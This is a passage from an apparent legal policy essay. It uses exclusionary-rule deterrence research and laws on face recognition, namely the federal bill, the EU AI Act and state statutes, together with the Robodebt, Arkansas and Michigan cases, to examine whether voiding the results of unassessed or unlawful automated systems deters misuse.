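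Suppose N is 2, E is 10 and C is 5. With no exclusionary rule, the search is worth 12, which is more than C, so the chief wants it done. If the chance of exclusion is 80%, the value falls to 4 and the search is no longer worth doing. But if taking the gun is worth 6 in itself, the total is 8 even with that chance of exclusion, and the search goes ahead. An officer who can cut the chance of exclusion to 10% by lying raises the value of the first search from 4 to 11, which makes it worth doing again.

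### Arrests, convictions and crime

Dallin Oaks, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, combined court records, police statistics and earlier surveys in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970), the first broad attempt to measure the rule's effects.

In Chicago's gambling cases in 1950, 77% of defendants asked the court to suppress evidence and judges granted 99% of those motions, so about three-quarters of all gambling defendants went free because of an illegal search. In Oaks's sample of 12 court days in 1969, the share who went free this way was 45%. By then the share had risen from 19% to 33% for drug defendants and had barely changed, at about a quarter, for people accused of carrying concealed weapons.

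Illinois had adopted the exclusionary rule long before 1950, so these figures can't show how police behaved without it. They show that officers kept making searches that courts regularly rejected. The students who collected the 1950 data suspected that police were using gambling raids as harassment and didn't much need convictions, which would mean that N in the formula was large enough on its own.

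Oaks compared Cincinnati before and after *Mapp*, because Ohio had no exclusionary rule until that decision. Arrests and convictions for drugs and weapons showed no visible change after 1961. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year to 308, but gambling raids had started falling in 1959, two years before the decision. Oaks concluded that his data gave little support to the deterrence theory but did not disprove it.

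Other researchers disagreed about how to interpret such results. *Search and Seizure* (Spiotto, 1973) also examined suppression motions in Chicago and found little effect on how police gathered evidence. *Is The Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?* (Canon) presented new data and warned against concluding too soon that the rule had failed.

Court rulings on motions to suppress evidence are an unreliable measure of police conduct. Chicago police filed charges without a prosecutor's review, so illegal searches came to light in court. In Washington, D.C., prosecutors checked cases first and dropped some whose evidence they expected to lose. Judges there granted 16% of suppression motions in felony drug cases, while Chicago judges granted 97% in drug cases. Much of that gap came from the screening and other differences between the two court systems, so it is weak evidence of which police force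 behaved better.

Thomas Davies tried to count the cases lost at every stage, including those that prosecutors rejected, in a 1983 review based largely on California data. He estimated that the state lost between 0.6% and 2.35% of all felony arrests because of illegal searches, and between 2.8% and 7.1% of felony drug arrests. Bandes (2018) notes that courts in Davies's data excluded very little evidence in cases of violent crime. A low figure suggests that the rule does little harm to prosecutions, but this may be because police search lawfully or because they lie successfully about their searches.

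Davies's method also misses searches that police decide not to make. Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, looked for the effects of those forgone searches in crime statistics. They compared the 24 states that *Mapp* forced to adopt the rule with 24 that already had it, expecting police in the first group to replace searches with less effective methods. They estimated that *Mapp* led to 18% more assaults, 7.7% more robberies, 6.3% more burglaries and about 4% more larcenies and car thefts, mostly because of increases in smaller cities. An abstract published by the Independent Institute, where Rubin is a research fellow, gives the increase in assaults as 30%.

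Assault shows the largest increase, which is odd because suppression motions are rare in assault cases. Dripps also notes that voluntary adoption of the rule was associated with a fall in crime, which Atkins and Rubin attribute to differences in the kinds of state that chose it. Dripps replies that the same reasoning could undermine their main result, because states that had resisted the rule may have been quicker to move police from ordinary crime to drugs in the 1960s, which would have raised reported crime there even without *Mapp*.

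### Training and warrants

There is better evidence that police prepared more carefully, though much of it comes from what people told researchers. Bandes reports that there was reason to think police had no training in search law before the threat of exclusion. An encyclopedia entry, *Exclusionary Rule*, describes a "dramatic impact" in states that had not excluded evidence before *Mapp*. Police in major cities went from using a handful of warrants a year to hundreds, and added search law to their training programmes.

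In 1963 the political scientist Stuart Nagel sent questionnaires to police chiefs, prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and civil liberties officials in every state, and 113 of the 250 replied. Oaks reproduces the answers. In states that *Mapp* had forced to adopt the exclusionary rule, 75% of respondents said police searches had become more lawful since 1960, compared with 57% in states that already had the rule. But 43% of the first group thought searches had become less effective, compared with 9% of the second. These results are opinions, and more than half of the recipients did not reply.

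For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (1987), Myron Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers. They told him that they usually learned why a court had excluded their evidence and took more care afterwards. They used warrants for most planned searches, and having evidence repeatedly excluded could damage an officer's prospects in the department. Most agreed that police sometimes distort the facts in court. Orfield's sample was small and came from a specialised unit that wanted convictions, so we can learn little from it about officers who make arrests mainly to clear people off a street corner.

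Warrants do seem to select promising searches. Dripps collects studies in which police found at least some of what they were looking for in 64% and 70% of warrant searches in a Connecticut jurisdiction, in 74% to 89% in six other cities, and in 65% of drug searches in San Diego. He takes probable cause to mean roughly a one-in-two chance of finding evidence, so these searches succeeded more often than the law required. Nobody has comparable figures from before *Mapp*. Dripps attributes the high rates largely to the time it takes to get a warrant, which discourages police from applying in weak cases. The rates didn't change dramatically after *Leon* reduced the risk that a careless application would lead to evidence being excluded.

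### Changed testimony

Columbia law students found both better compliance and probable lying by New York City police in a study that Oaks analyses at length. New York had no exclusionary rule before *Mapp*. The students compared police accounts of minor drug arrests in the six-month periods just before and just after the decision. After *Mapp*, courts could exclude drugs that an officer found hidden on someone he had no lawful reason to search. But an officer could lawfully seize drugs that a suspect had dropped in front of him or was holding openly.

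| | Arrests before | Arrests after | Drugs hidden on the person, before | Drugs hidden on the person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics Bureau | 1,468 | 726 | 35% | 3% |
| Uniformed police | 316 | 330 | 31% | 9% |

The Narcotics Bureau halved its arrests, as one would expect if it had given up many unlawful searches. The students thought the bureau changed quickly because it was small, close-knit and easy for commanders to retrain. Oaks accepted the fall in arrests as some evidence of past illegality but saw no proof that the remaining arrests were lawful.

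After *Mapp*, uniformed officers made slightly more arrests and described them differently. Drugs hidden on the suspect accounted for about 98 of their arrests before the ruling and 30 after it. Arrests in which the suspect had dropped the drugs or held them in view rose from about 88 to 132. The students concluded that uniformed police were inventing grounds for arrest, and the two judges and two prosecutors they interviewed also doubted that practice had really improved.

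There is an innocent explanation for some of the change. Police and prosecutors told Oaks that officers had learned to rush at suspects, hoping they would panic and throw away their drugs. A catch-all category also grew from 32% to 43% of uniformed officers' arrests, and nobody knows what it included.

Oaks found more direct evidence in interviews with a senior officer in a large police department. The officer said that when specialist detectives helped patrolmen write their arrest reports, they twisted the facts in about a third of cases. A patrolman who had lost sight of a fleeing suspect for a minute would report "never losing sight of the defendant". If police searched a known professional thief's car and found stolen goods under the seat, about 98% of the time they would say the goods had been in plain view. These were one man's estimates, but he was describing his colleagues and had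 little reason to exaggerate.

### The guilty defendant and the unpunished officer

The oldest complaint about exclusion is that it may free a guilty defendant but does nothing for an innocent person whose home police searched illegally without finding anything. The officer isn't fined and still draws his salary. Oaks wanted to abolish the rule for searches and let victims sue the officers or their employers instead.

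Dripps answers that most of the lost convictions result from the Fourth Amendment itself. If the police had obeyed it, they would never have found the evidence. Any other remedy that stopped unlawful searches would prevent the same convictions, but less visibly, because no judge would have to release anyone.

Damages wouldn't necessarily reach the officer either, since cities usually pay for officers' lawyers and any award. Dripps argues that both remedies work mainly through police managers, who decide how to train and discipline their staff. The majority in *Hudson* suggested that lawsuits and more professional policing had reduced the need for exclusion, but it couldn't find one successful suit over the kind of unlawful entry in that case. On the growth of professionalism, it cited the work of Samuel Walker, a historian of policing. Walker protested that the Court's own rules, including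 exclusion, had helped produce that growth.

Dripps's first reply is convincing for most searches, but he acknowledges an exception. When police had probable cause but didn't bother to get a warrant, they could have found the same evidence lawfully, so the loss does come from the exclusionary rule.

Breaching a duty to assess AI will often make no difference to the evidence obtained. If a police force fails to test an accurate face recognition system, most of its matches will be the same as if it had run the test. A court that followed *Hudson*, or applied inevitable discovery, might then admit nearly all of them. Legislators who copy the exclusionary rule into a face recognition bill therefore need to say whether a match counts as tainted when a test would not have changed it.

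### Weighing exclusion case by case

For a long time, Canada had no exclusionary rule for searches and relied on police discipline and damages. In 1970 its Supreme Court rejected an attempt by Ontario's appeal court to let judges exclude evidence that would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms added similar wording to the constitution in 1982. Since *R. v. Grant* (2009), Canadian judges have weighed the seriousness of the breach and its effect on the accused against society's interest in deciding the case on its merits. A judge can therefore admit a murder weapon if the police made a minor mistake but exclude it if they deliberately abused their powers.

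Pizzi (2013) wants the United States to overrule *Mapp* and adopt a proportional rule of this general kind, arguing that consistent and proportionate penalties deter better than occasional very harsh ones. But police may expect judges to be most forgiving when the evidence matters most, and so have the least reason to take care in serious cases. *Herring* has already moved US law some way towards a proportional rule by making exclusion depend on how badly the police behaved.

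### From one search to thousands of uses

The New York figures suggest that voiding improves preparation most where managers want results that courts will accept and can control how their staff work. Lying is the bigger danger where one person writes the only account. In a street arrest, the evidence is usually the officer's word against the defendant's. A face recognition system can leave logs of every search, and an independent expert can rerun an accuracy test, so a false result is easier to expose. But an organisation has more time than a patrolman to arrange a flattering test. It can leave out difficult images and have lawyers edit the report before there is any defendant to object.

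Repeated use also raises the chance of detection. Suppose a police force never tested its system and prosecutes 30 people the system identified. If each defence lawyer has an independent 5% chance of discovering that the system was never tested, the chance that at least one will is about 79%. This is far above the 10% at which voiding could begin to work in the earlier example, provided that the discovery also puts the other 29 cases at risk.

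Judges may be reluctant to exclude evidence obtained through noncompliant AI use. The majority in *Hudson* called exclusion a "massive remedy" in a case about one man's gun and drugs, and a ruling against an entire AI system could reopen hundreds of convictions. Police who want a face match only as intelligence would also have little to lose from exclusion, like the Chicago officers who raided gambling dens without needing a conviction.

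## Face recognition results barred when the system was not assessed or authorised

A court that followed *Hudson* could admit a match from an untested system on the ground that a test would have changed nothing. The Facial Recognition Act of 2025, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would prevent this by making the missing test itself a reason to exclude the match, even if the software picked the right person. The European and state rules already enacted mostly depend on other conditions, such as whether police had permission to search.

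### One untested search, from the camera to the trial

Suppose the bill becomes law, and the imagined city's police still haven't tested their new software when the testing rules take effect 18 months later. A man robs a shop at gunpoint, and officers want to search a database of driving licence photos for his face.

Investigators need a court order before running a face recognition search. The prosecutor has to show probable cause that the person in the picture committed one of a list of serious crimes, and explain why other ways of identifying the person have failed or probably would. But the application doesn't have to include test results, so a judge could approve the search without learning that nobody had tested the software.

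Section 106 makes the search unlawful anyway. Officers may not use a new system, "or information derived from it", until it has been independently tested for accuracy and for differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. It then needs the benchmark and operational tests every year. The bill also bans any system that falls short of "a sufficiently high level of accuracy" on the benchmark. A Justice Department official would set that level by a separate rule, and it is unclear what would happen if the rule came late.

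The ban on using derived information applies to detectives as well as prosecutors. An officer who visits a suspect because of a match from a system that was not assessed breaks the law, even if the case never goes to court.

In the example, the software returns a name. Under the bill, a match alone can't justify an arrest, so officers show a set of photographs to the shop assistant, who picks out the same man. They arrest him, search his flat under a warrant and find the gun.

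Section 108 then requires the police to give him the court order, the picture they searched with, any changes they made to it, the ranked candidate list and the accuracy or bias reports. In this case there are no reports to hand over. Unlike a missing audit under New York City's hiring law, their absence would be strong evidence of a violation, because every face recognition system that police use would need accuracy and bias tests.

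At trial, section 107 makes the match inadmissible. It also excludes the gun and the shop assistant's identification as derived evidence if the police would not have had them without the search. Under section 3, evidence counts as "derived" however indirect the connection, so prosecutors couldn't rely on attenuation as they did in the Utah case. The exclusion clause has no good-faith exception.

The causal test also concerns the search rather than the missing accuracy test, so the gun would be inadmissible even if prosecutors proved that the software would have passed easily.

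The drafting error in section 3 could undo much of this. Read literally, the section counts evidence as derived only if police would not have had it without face recognition and would also inevitably have found it by other means. Hardly anything could meet both conditions, so a prosecutor could argue that only the match itself is inadmissible. A court would probably reject that reading as absurd, but Congress would do better to correct the sentence.

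The bill leaves less room for sham assessments than most laws of this kind because outsiders run the tests and summaries of the yearly ones are published online. Police might still influence the operational test through the images they supply, although the bill requires these to be representative of the images officers use.

### Damages and the bill's gaps

The man in the example could also claim the $50,000 in damages, plus legal fees and possibly punitive damages. But the police had a court order, so they could plead good faith. He would have to argue that a force that knew it had skipped the test couldn't have acted in good faith. If he lost that claim, his only remedy for the missing test would be the exclusion of the evidence.

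Damages matter more to people whom exclusion can't help, such as someone the police tried to identify but never charged. That person has two years to sue, starting from the first reasonable opportunity to discover the violation. That opportunity may never come, because police only have to give the notice to people they arrest.

Some of the bill's other sanctions enforce its court-order rules better than its testing rules. The yearly audits check compliance with the rules on orders, civil rights and search logs, but not testing, so an audit could fail to trigger a suspension even if nobody had ever tested the system. A state or local government that substantially failed to comply with the act would lose 15% of a federal crime-control grant.

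The bill also covers only law enforcement. The FTC had to rely on its general consumer protection powers when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using untested face recognition on shoppers.

A minor provision would help researchers by requiring prosecutors to report each year how many searches they ran, how many arrests and convictions the searches contributed to, and how many motions to suppress the results judges granted or denied. Oaks had to piece together much poorer figures from court files.

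As of September 2026, the bill had six sponsors, all Democrats, and the U.S. Congress had taken no action on it since sending it to committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Live face recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act is strictest about live face recognition, which compares the faces of people in a public place with a database as cameras film them. Police may use it only to look for a specific individual, and only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack.

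Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, *Prohibited AI Practices*, requires police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system in an EU database and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority before a face recognition search. In urgent cases, they can register the system late and apply for authorisation up to 24 hours after they start, but they must still complete the assessment first.

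Suppose police urgently search for a man who has threatened to attack a railway station, using a face recognition system they have never assessed, and find him that evening. When they apply for authorisation the next morning, the judge has to refuse, because Article 5(2) allows authorisation only after an assessment. Under Article 5(3), the police must then stop the search at once and delete all its data, results and outputs.

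The missing assessment therefore voids the match only if it leads to a refusal. If the judge overlooks the gap and approves the search, Article 5(3) doesn't require the police to delete anything. Read literally, it doesn't require deletion if they never apply, either. Such a search would still be illegal, and other laws might require the police to erase the data. But it is odd that the deletion duty applies to police who asked for permission too late and not to those who never asked. The American bill's emergency rule would avoid this problem by giving police 12 hours to apply and making them destroy what they learned if they had no order, whatever the reason.

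The European duty is also limited to the outputs of the search. Article 5 doesn't mention evidence that officers find by following up a match, such as a weapon, so whether a court can consider it depends on each country's rules of evidence. A superficial assessment might also be enough to get authorisation from a judge who has little time to read it.

### Recorded footage and recalls

Many police searches start from a recording, such as the still from the shop's camera. Article 26(10) sets a weaker rule for these. Police must apply for authorisation before the search or within 48 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. But they need no authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption seems to cover the shop robbery, and probably most of the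 400 searches in the imagined city.

Article 27 would still require police to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but Article 26(10) doesn't void a match if they fail to do so.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left the deletion rules unchanged but delayed Articles 26 and 27, which will now apply to police face recognition from 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, so on its plain wording police already need an assessment to use live recognition.

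The amendments also make assessments easier to write. Deployers may copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment into the new one, and the EU's AI Office will provide a template questionnaire, including an automated tool. This saves police from duplicating work, but it also makes it easier to produce a document that only looks complete.

Under Article 79, by contrast, if a national authority finds that an AI system is risky and breaks the act's rules, it can require the company responsible to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers. These measures would leave earlier matches in police files. Recalls are also better suited to defective products. If the software works well but one police force skipped its assessment, there may be nothing to recall.

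### State laws that already bar results

Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* counted 15 US states with limits on police use of face recognition in 2024. At least two of them, Maine and Maryland, bar the use of unlawfully obtained results as evidence.

The Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) prohibits most government use of face recognition. Police investigating a serious crime can ask the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles to run a search if they have probable cause to believe the person in the picture committed it. If officials break the rules, for instance by using a private app, they must delete the resulting data when they discover the violation and can't use it as evidence.

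The wording leaves room for argument. The exclusion applies to "facial surveillance data", which may not include a gun that police found by following up a match. It covers proceedings before any public official, department, regulatory body or authority, but doesn't mention courts. Another clause allows officials to use evidence from a face search "related to an investigation of a specific crime", and a prosecutor could try to apply that clause to almost any police search.

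Maine doesn't require an accuracy test for face recognition software. Its law can void a result because police had no right to run the search, but not because the software was unchecked. Someone harmed by a violation can ask a court to order the agency to comply, but this section of the law doesn't provide for damages.

According to the text published by Counsel Stack, Maryland prosecutors can't introduce a face recognition result that police generated in violation of the state's limits, or any evidence later derived from it, for any purpose in a criminal or juvenile case. The ban exempts some derived evidence that would qualify under the exceptions to the exclusionary rule. Maryland Statutes' *§ 2-502* (2026) generally bars even lawful results from criminal proceedings, except at early stages such as a request for a warrant.

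Biometric Update's *Montana law restricting facial recognition use by police, public agencies takes effect* reports that an individual can claim $1,000 under Montana's law for a negligent violation, or more if the actual damage was greater. In cases brought by the state's attorney general, damages start at $10,000, a fifth of what the federal bill would let one person claim.

### The New York case

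In June 2025 a New York judge dismissed a prosecution after criticising how the authorities had used face recognition, but she didn't exclude the match (FindLaw, *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*).

Police were trying to identify a young man from video of an alleged assault. Their own software found no match, and department policy limited them to searching arrest and parole photographs. A fire marshal then ran the man's image through Clearview AI, which the fire department licensed. The search apparently returned hundreds of results, including pictures from a high school graduation.

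The police worked out the young man's name from there. The marshal sent them his driving licence photograph, which they would have needed a court's permission to get themselves. The police altered the length of his neck in the photograph before showing it to the complainant, who identified him. Nobody disputed that the police would not have identified him without the Clearview search and the licence photograph.

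Under a rule like section 107, an unlawful Clearview search would probably have made the complainant's identification inadmissible, and the prosecution had nothing else linking the defendant to the incident. The case actually ended because of a missed deadline. New York prosecutors must certify that they have disclosed their evidence before a court will treat them as ready for trial. These prosecutors learned of the fire department's role only after the defence prompted them to ask, more than four months after the defendant's first court appearance. They then certified their disclosure as complete without having the department's records.

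The judge ruled the certificate invalid, so the time limit had kept running. She counted 187 days of delay, four more than the law allowed.

The face recognition records weren't essential to this result. The judge found that each of the other disclosure failures would have invalidated the certificate by itself. They included late medical records and missing information about the altered photograph.

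The fire department took almost five months to produce seven pages, even with a court-approved subpoena. The Legal Aid Society's *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records* describes a later lawsuit for records of how the department uses the technology.

### Searches that never reach a judge

The defence in New York found out about the search, but many defendants may never learn that police ran one. Police can use a match to find a suspect, collect ordinary evidence against him and leave the match out of their reports. Lawyers call this parallel construction. Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, advises defence lawyers to look for unexplained jumps in an investigation, such as a blurred video on Monday and a named suspect on Tuesday with no witness interviews in between. Resch gives no figures for how often police hide searches, which is hard to measure because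 the searches are hidden.

A hidden match can also mislead a witness. *Our Framework*, a guide for state lawmakers from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, points out that face recognition may select an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit. A witness who sees that person's photograph is then more likely to make the same mistake, and the jury may hear from the witness but not about the match.

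Some lawmakers want to let police use AI outputs as leads but prohibit them as evidence. This is the stated aim of the New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), but its operative clauses only require a state agency to write a protocol for police and don't contain the prohibition.

If a ban covered only the match, police would lose very little, since a gun or a witness found through the match is usually more persuasive than a candidate list. Even a ban that also covers evidence found through the match works only if someone discovers the search.

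Concealment can greatly reduce the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, 30 defence lawyers each had a 5% chance of learning that the system was untested, so the chance that at least one would find out was about 79%. If police leave the searches out of their reports and each lawyer's chance falls to 0.5%, the combined chance is only about 14%. If a notice rule raises each lawyer's chance to 10%, it is about 96%. These figures assume that the lawyers' chances are independent, so a force that hides every search in the same way could face a lower chance of discovery than they suggest.

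The federal bill may not give police a strong reason to obey the notice rule, because it excludes evidence only if the "use of facial recognition" broke the law, and a failure to give notice happens after that use. A court could decide that police who tested their system, got an order and then hid the search may still use the evidence.

Maryland has gone further. Maryland Statutes' *§ 2-504* (2026) requires prosecutors to disclose which face recognition systems and databases police searched, and any results that led to further investigation. According to the Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025), a Maryland appeals court ruled in August 2025 that a trial judge should have dismissed a case after prosecutors failed to disclose a search in time. The risk of losing the whole case gives prosecutors a much stronger reason to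 ask detectives how they found the suspect.

Once the defence knows about a match, ordinary search law may be enough to exclude the evidence. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that in January 2025 a trial judge in Cleveland threw out evidence because police had used a Clearview match to get a search warrant. The judge compared the match to an anonymous tip, which can't establish probable cause on its own, and that reasoning would apply to a tested system too.

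The Policing Project's framework would try other remedies before excluding evidence. Police would have to show that a system is fit for its purpose before they get approval to use it. Outside auditors would check how police used it and publish their findings, and a regulator could fine the agency or suspend its use of the system. If lawmakers decided that these remedies were not enough to deter misuse, a state could also exclude evidence obtained through a "substantial violation". Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a missing assessment was substantial.

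This order of remedies makes sense for leads. A suspension stops police from getting leads at all, including those they never meant to use in court. Auditors with access to the search logs can also find violations that no defendant could challenge. In the imagined city, 370 of the 400 searches didn't lead to an arrest, and an exclusion rule gives nobody a reason to look at them.

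## Benefit and debt decisions cancelled after unlawful automation

Australia ran an unlawful debt system for more than four years before cancelling its results, and faulty automated systems in Arkansas and Michigan each ran for about two years. They lasted this long even though people accused of owing money to a benefits agency usually get a letter and a right to appeal, which should make unlawful decisions easier to catch than hidden face recognition searches.

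### How averaging produced a debt

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and a person's earnings in a fortnight reduce that fortnight's benefit. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, introduced a system that automatically compared the earnings people had reported with tax records. It became known as Robodebt. The tax office held only yearly totals, so the software spread each total evenly over the year. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the reported earnings, the software treated the gap as a possible overpayment.

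Suppose, to simplify the real formula, that a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A cook earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and draws the full $500 for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The software divides her $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight. That would have entitled her to only $50 a fortnight, so she appears to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

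The cook could use payslips to show she didn't owe the money, but the system went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and many people no longer had theirs. If she couldn't explain the gap, the department would demand the money. It could deduct the debt from later benefits, take her tax refund or recover the money from her bank account.

Officials had used averaging for more than 30 years, but only after an investigation had failed to establish what someone earned each fortnight. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, explains why they wanted to automate it. The department could investigate about 30,000 of the riskiest cases a year, while tax records for 2013–14 alone had raised questions about 260,000 people. Officials found 866,857 unexamined cases over three years and estimated that pursuing them automatically would bring in $1.2 billion (all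 Robodebt figures here are in Australian dollars).

### The advice before launch

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy, and its staff identified the problem eight months before the launch. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, advised that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how anyone could defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. He added that the department could not let such a debt "reach a tribunal" and would have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review. In December an in-house lawyer agreed in more cautious terms.

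Nobody told the payments department about the objection before Christmas. Officials there seem to have learned of it by mid-January, when they warned their minister that the plan would need a change of policy and possibly of the law. In February they told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, that his department thought new legislation was necessary. The warning had been dropped by early March, and the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, stated that no legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

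The payments department did little real legal checking of its own. On a checklist attached to a draft in December 2014, officials recorded that they had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that officials had consulted any of the department's lawyers. In January officials sent the lawyers three questions, but none was about whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only those questions.

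The Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in the payments department, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared.

### Cancelling one debt at a time

Tribunals did cancel Robodebts. Justice Beach notes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the government kept using the system despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Most of those decisions were unpublished, and each settled only the case before the tribunal. If 100 people each get a false demand for $2,000 and five appeal successfully, an agency that collects from the rest still gains $190,000.

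A payments department employee later described a consensus, reached after talks with the department's lawyers, that reviews and appeals "effectively mitigated" the risk of inaccurate debts. On that view, cancelling a wrong debt was a normal part of running the system and gave nobody a reason to fix the method.

An outside check by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also failed. The Ombudsman examined the system in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in that investigation.

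Getting a court to rule on the debts was harder than it should have been. Early in 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In a later case, the department had demanded about $2,750 from Deanna Amato, including a 10% penalty, and had taken her tax refund. After she sued, it decided that she owed $1.48, but the case continued because she had claimed interest on the refund.

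In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging were unlawful. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were invalid, because an average could not show that she owed anything.

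### Refunds and two settlements

The *Amato* declaration cancelled one person's debt. According to Beach, the government had by then unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In May 2020 it announced refunds, which it estimated at $721 million, and cancelled the unpaid demands.

A class action filed in November 2019 ended in a $112 million settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* reports that the court also declared debt decisions invalid, with some exceptions, if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data. The court and the government voided a very large number of individual debt decisions but did not cancel the whole programme. The government could still compare benefit records with tax data as long as it established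 what people had actually earned.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme then reopened the matter. In the preface to its *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. She found that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent. She also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal warning had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had to apply a different test, concluded that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

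The inquiry published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and were likely to cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. Beach approved the deal in June 2026. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which could bring more. The last individual payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the system started.

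Refunds and settlements could cost nearly $1.4 billion. The government returned most of the money the system had collected, so even a late cancellation cost it far more than it could have gained by skipping an honest legal check.

That loss didn't deter anyone in 2015, probably because it fell on taxpayers, as a fine on a public body does, and not on the officials who wanted the savings. The people who received the debt notices had already borne much of the harm. The 2025 settlement includes a category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither Withnell nor Wilson for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

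### Arkansas: a rule struck down for bad notice

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. In January 2016 the state's human services agency began using an algorithm to decide instead. The algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, sorts people into categories based on an assessment of their needs. Seven people with severe disabilities sued a year later, saying the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

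The seven won a temporary order in February 2017, but it protected only them. In May 2018, when the algorithm had been in use for 28 months, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the agency from using RUGs for anyone in the state. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge found that the public notice for the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. The order stopped the agency from applying the rule in future, but it didn't compensate anyone for care they had already missed.

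Three days later the agency asked state legislators to approve an emergency rule containing the same algorithm. An agency can adopt an emergency rule without public notice only if it identifies an "imminent peril" to the public or a conflict with federal requirements. Chief Justice Kemp (2019) recounts in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* that the official who signed the justification later testified that she knew of no facts showing such a peril. The agency nevertheless told the court that it was complying with the order. Griffen called this "manifestly preposterous", blocked the emergency rule and held the agency in contempt.

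The state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. Griffen had barred RUGs only until the agency "properly promulgated" a rule, and the majority held that the emergency procedure met that condition. Kemp dissented because he thought the agency had used the procedure to get around Griffen's order.

By the time of that ruling, the agency had also adopted a permanent rule through the ordinary process, with public comments and five hearings. Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018, less than five months after imposing it, and the agency went back to using the algorithm.

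The lawsuit had also exposed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. But the legal defect was in the notice, so the agency could fix it without proving that the algorithm gave people the care they needed. If voiding is meant to improve assessments, the order has to specify what the agency must show before it can use the system again.

New applicants suffered much of the harm from the ban. In June 2018, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were overdue for their yearly assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. By October there were almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue assessments, the newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reported. The agency said the ruling left it with no way to assess anyone. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the case, argued that nurses could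 have gone back to setting the hours. If he was right, the agency caused much of the backlog itself, and people without care waited while it defended its algorithm.

The agency replaced RUGs with a different system in January 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written by the beneficiaries' advocates, reports that the new system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost it before they could appeal. The advocates say they had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Three people who went without care for months sued, and the state settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). The 2018 loss had led the agency to hold hearings on a new rule, but apparently not to let people appeal before it cut off their care.

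### Michigan: fraud findings without a hearing

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, which produced the same kind of false discrepancy as Robodebt. The system then sent a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer used. If nobody replied within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without human review. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

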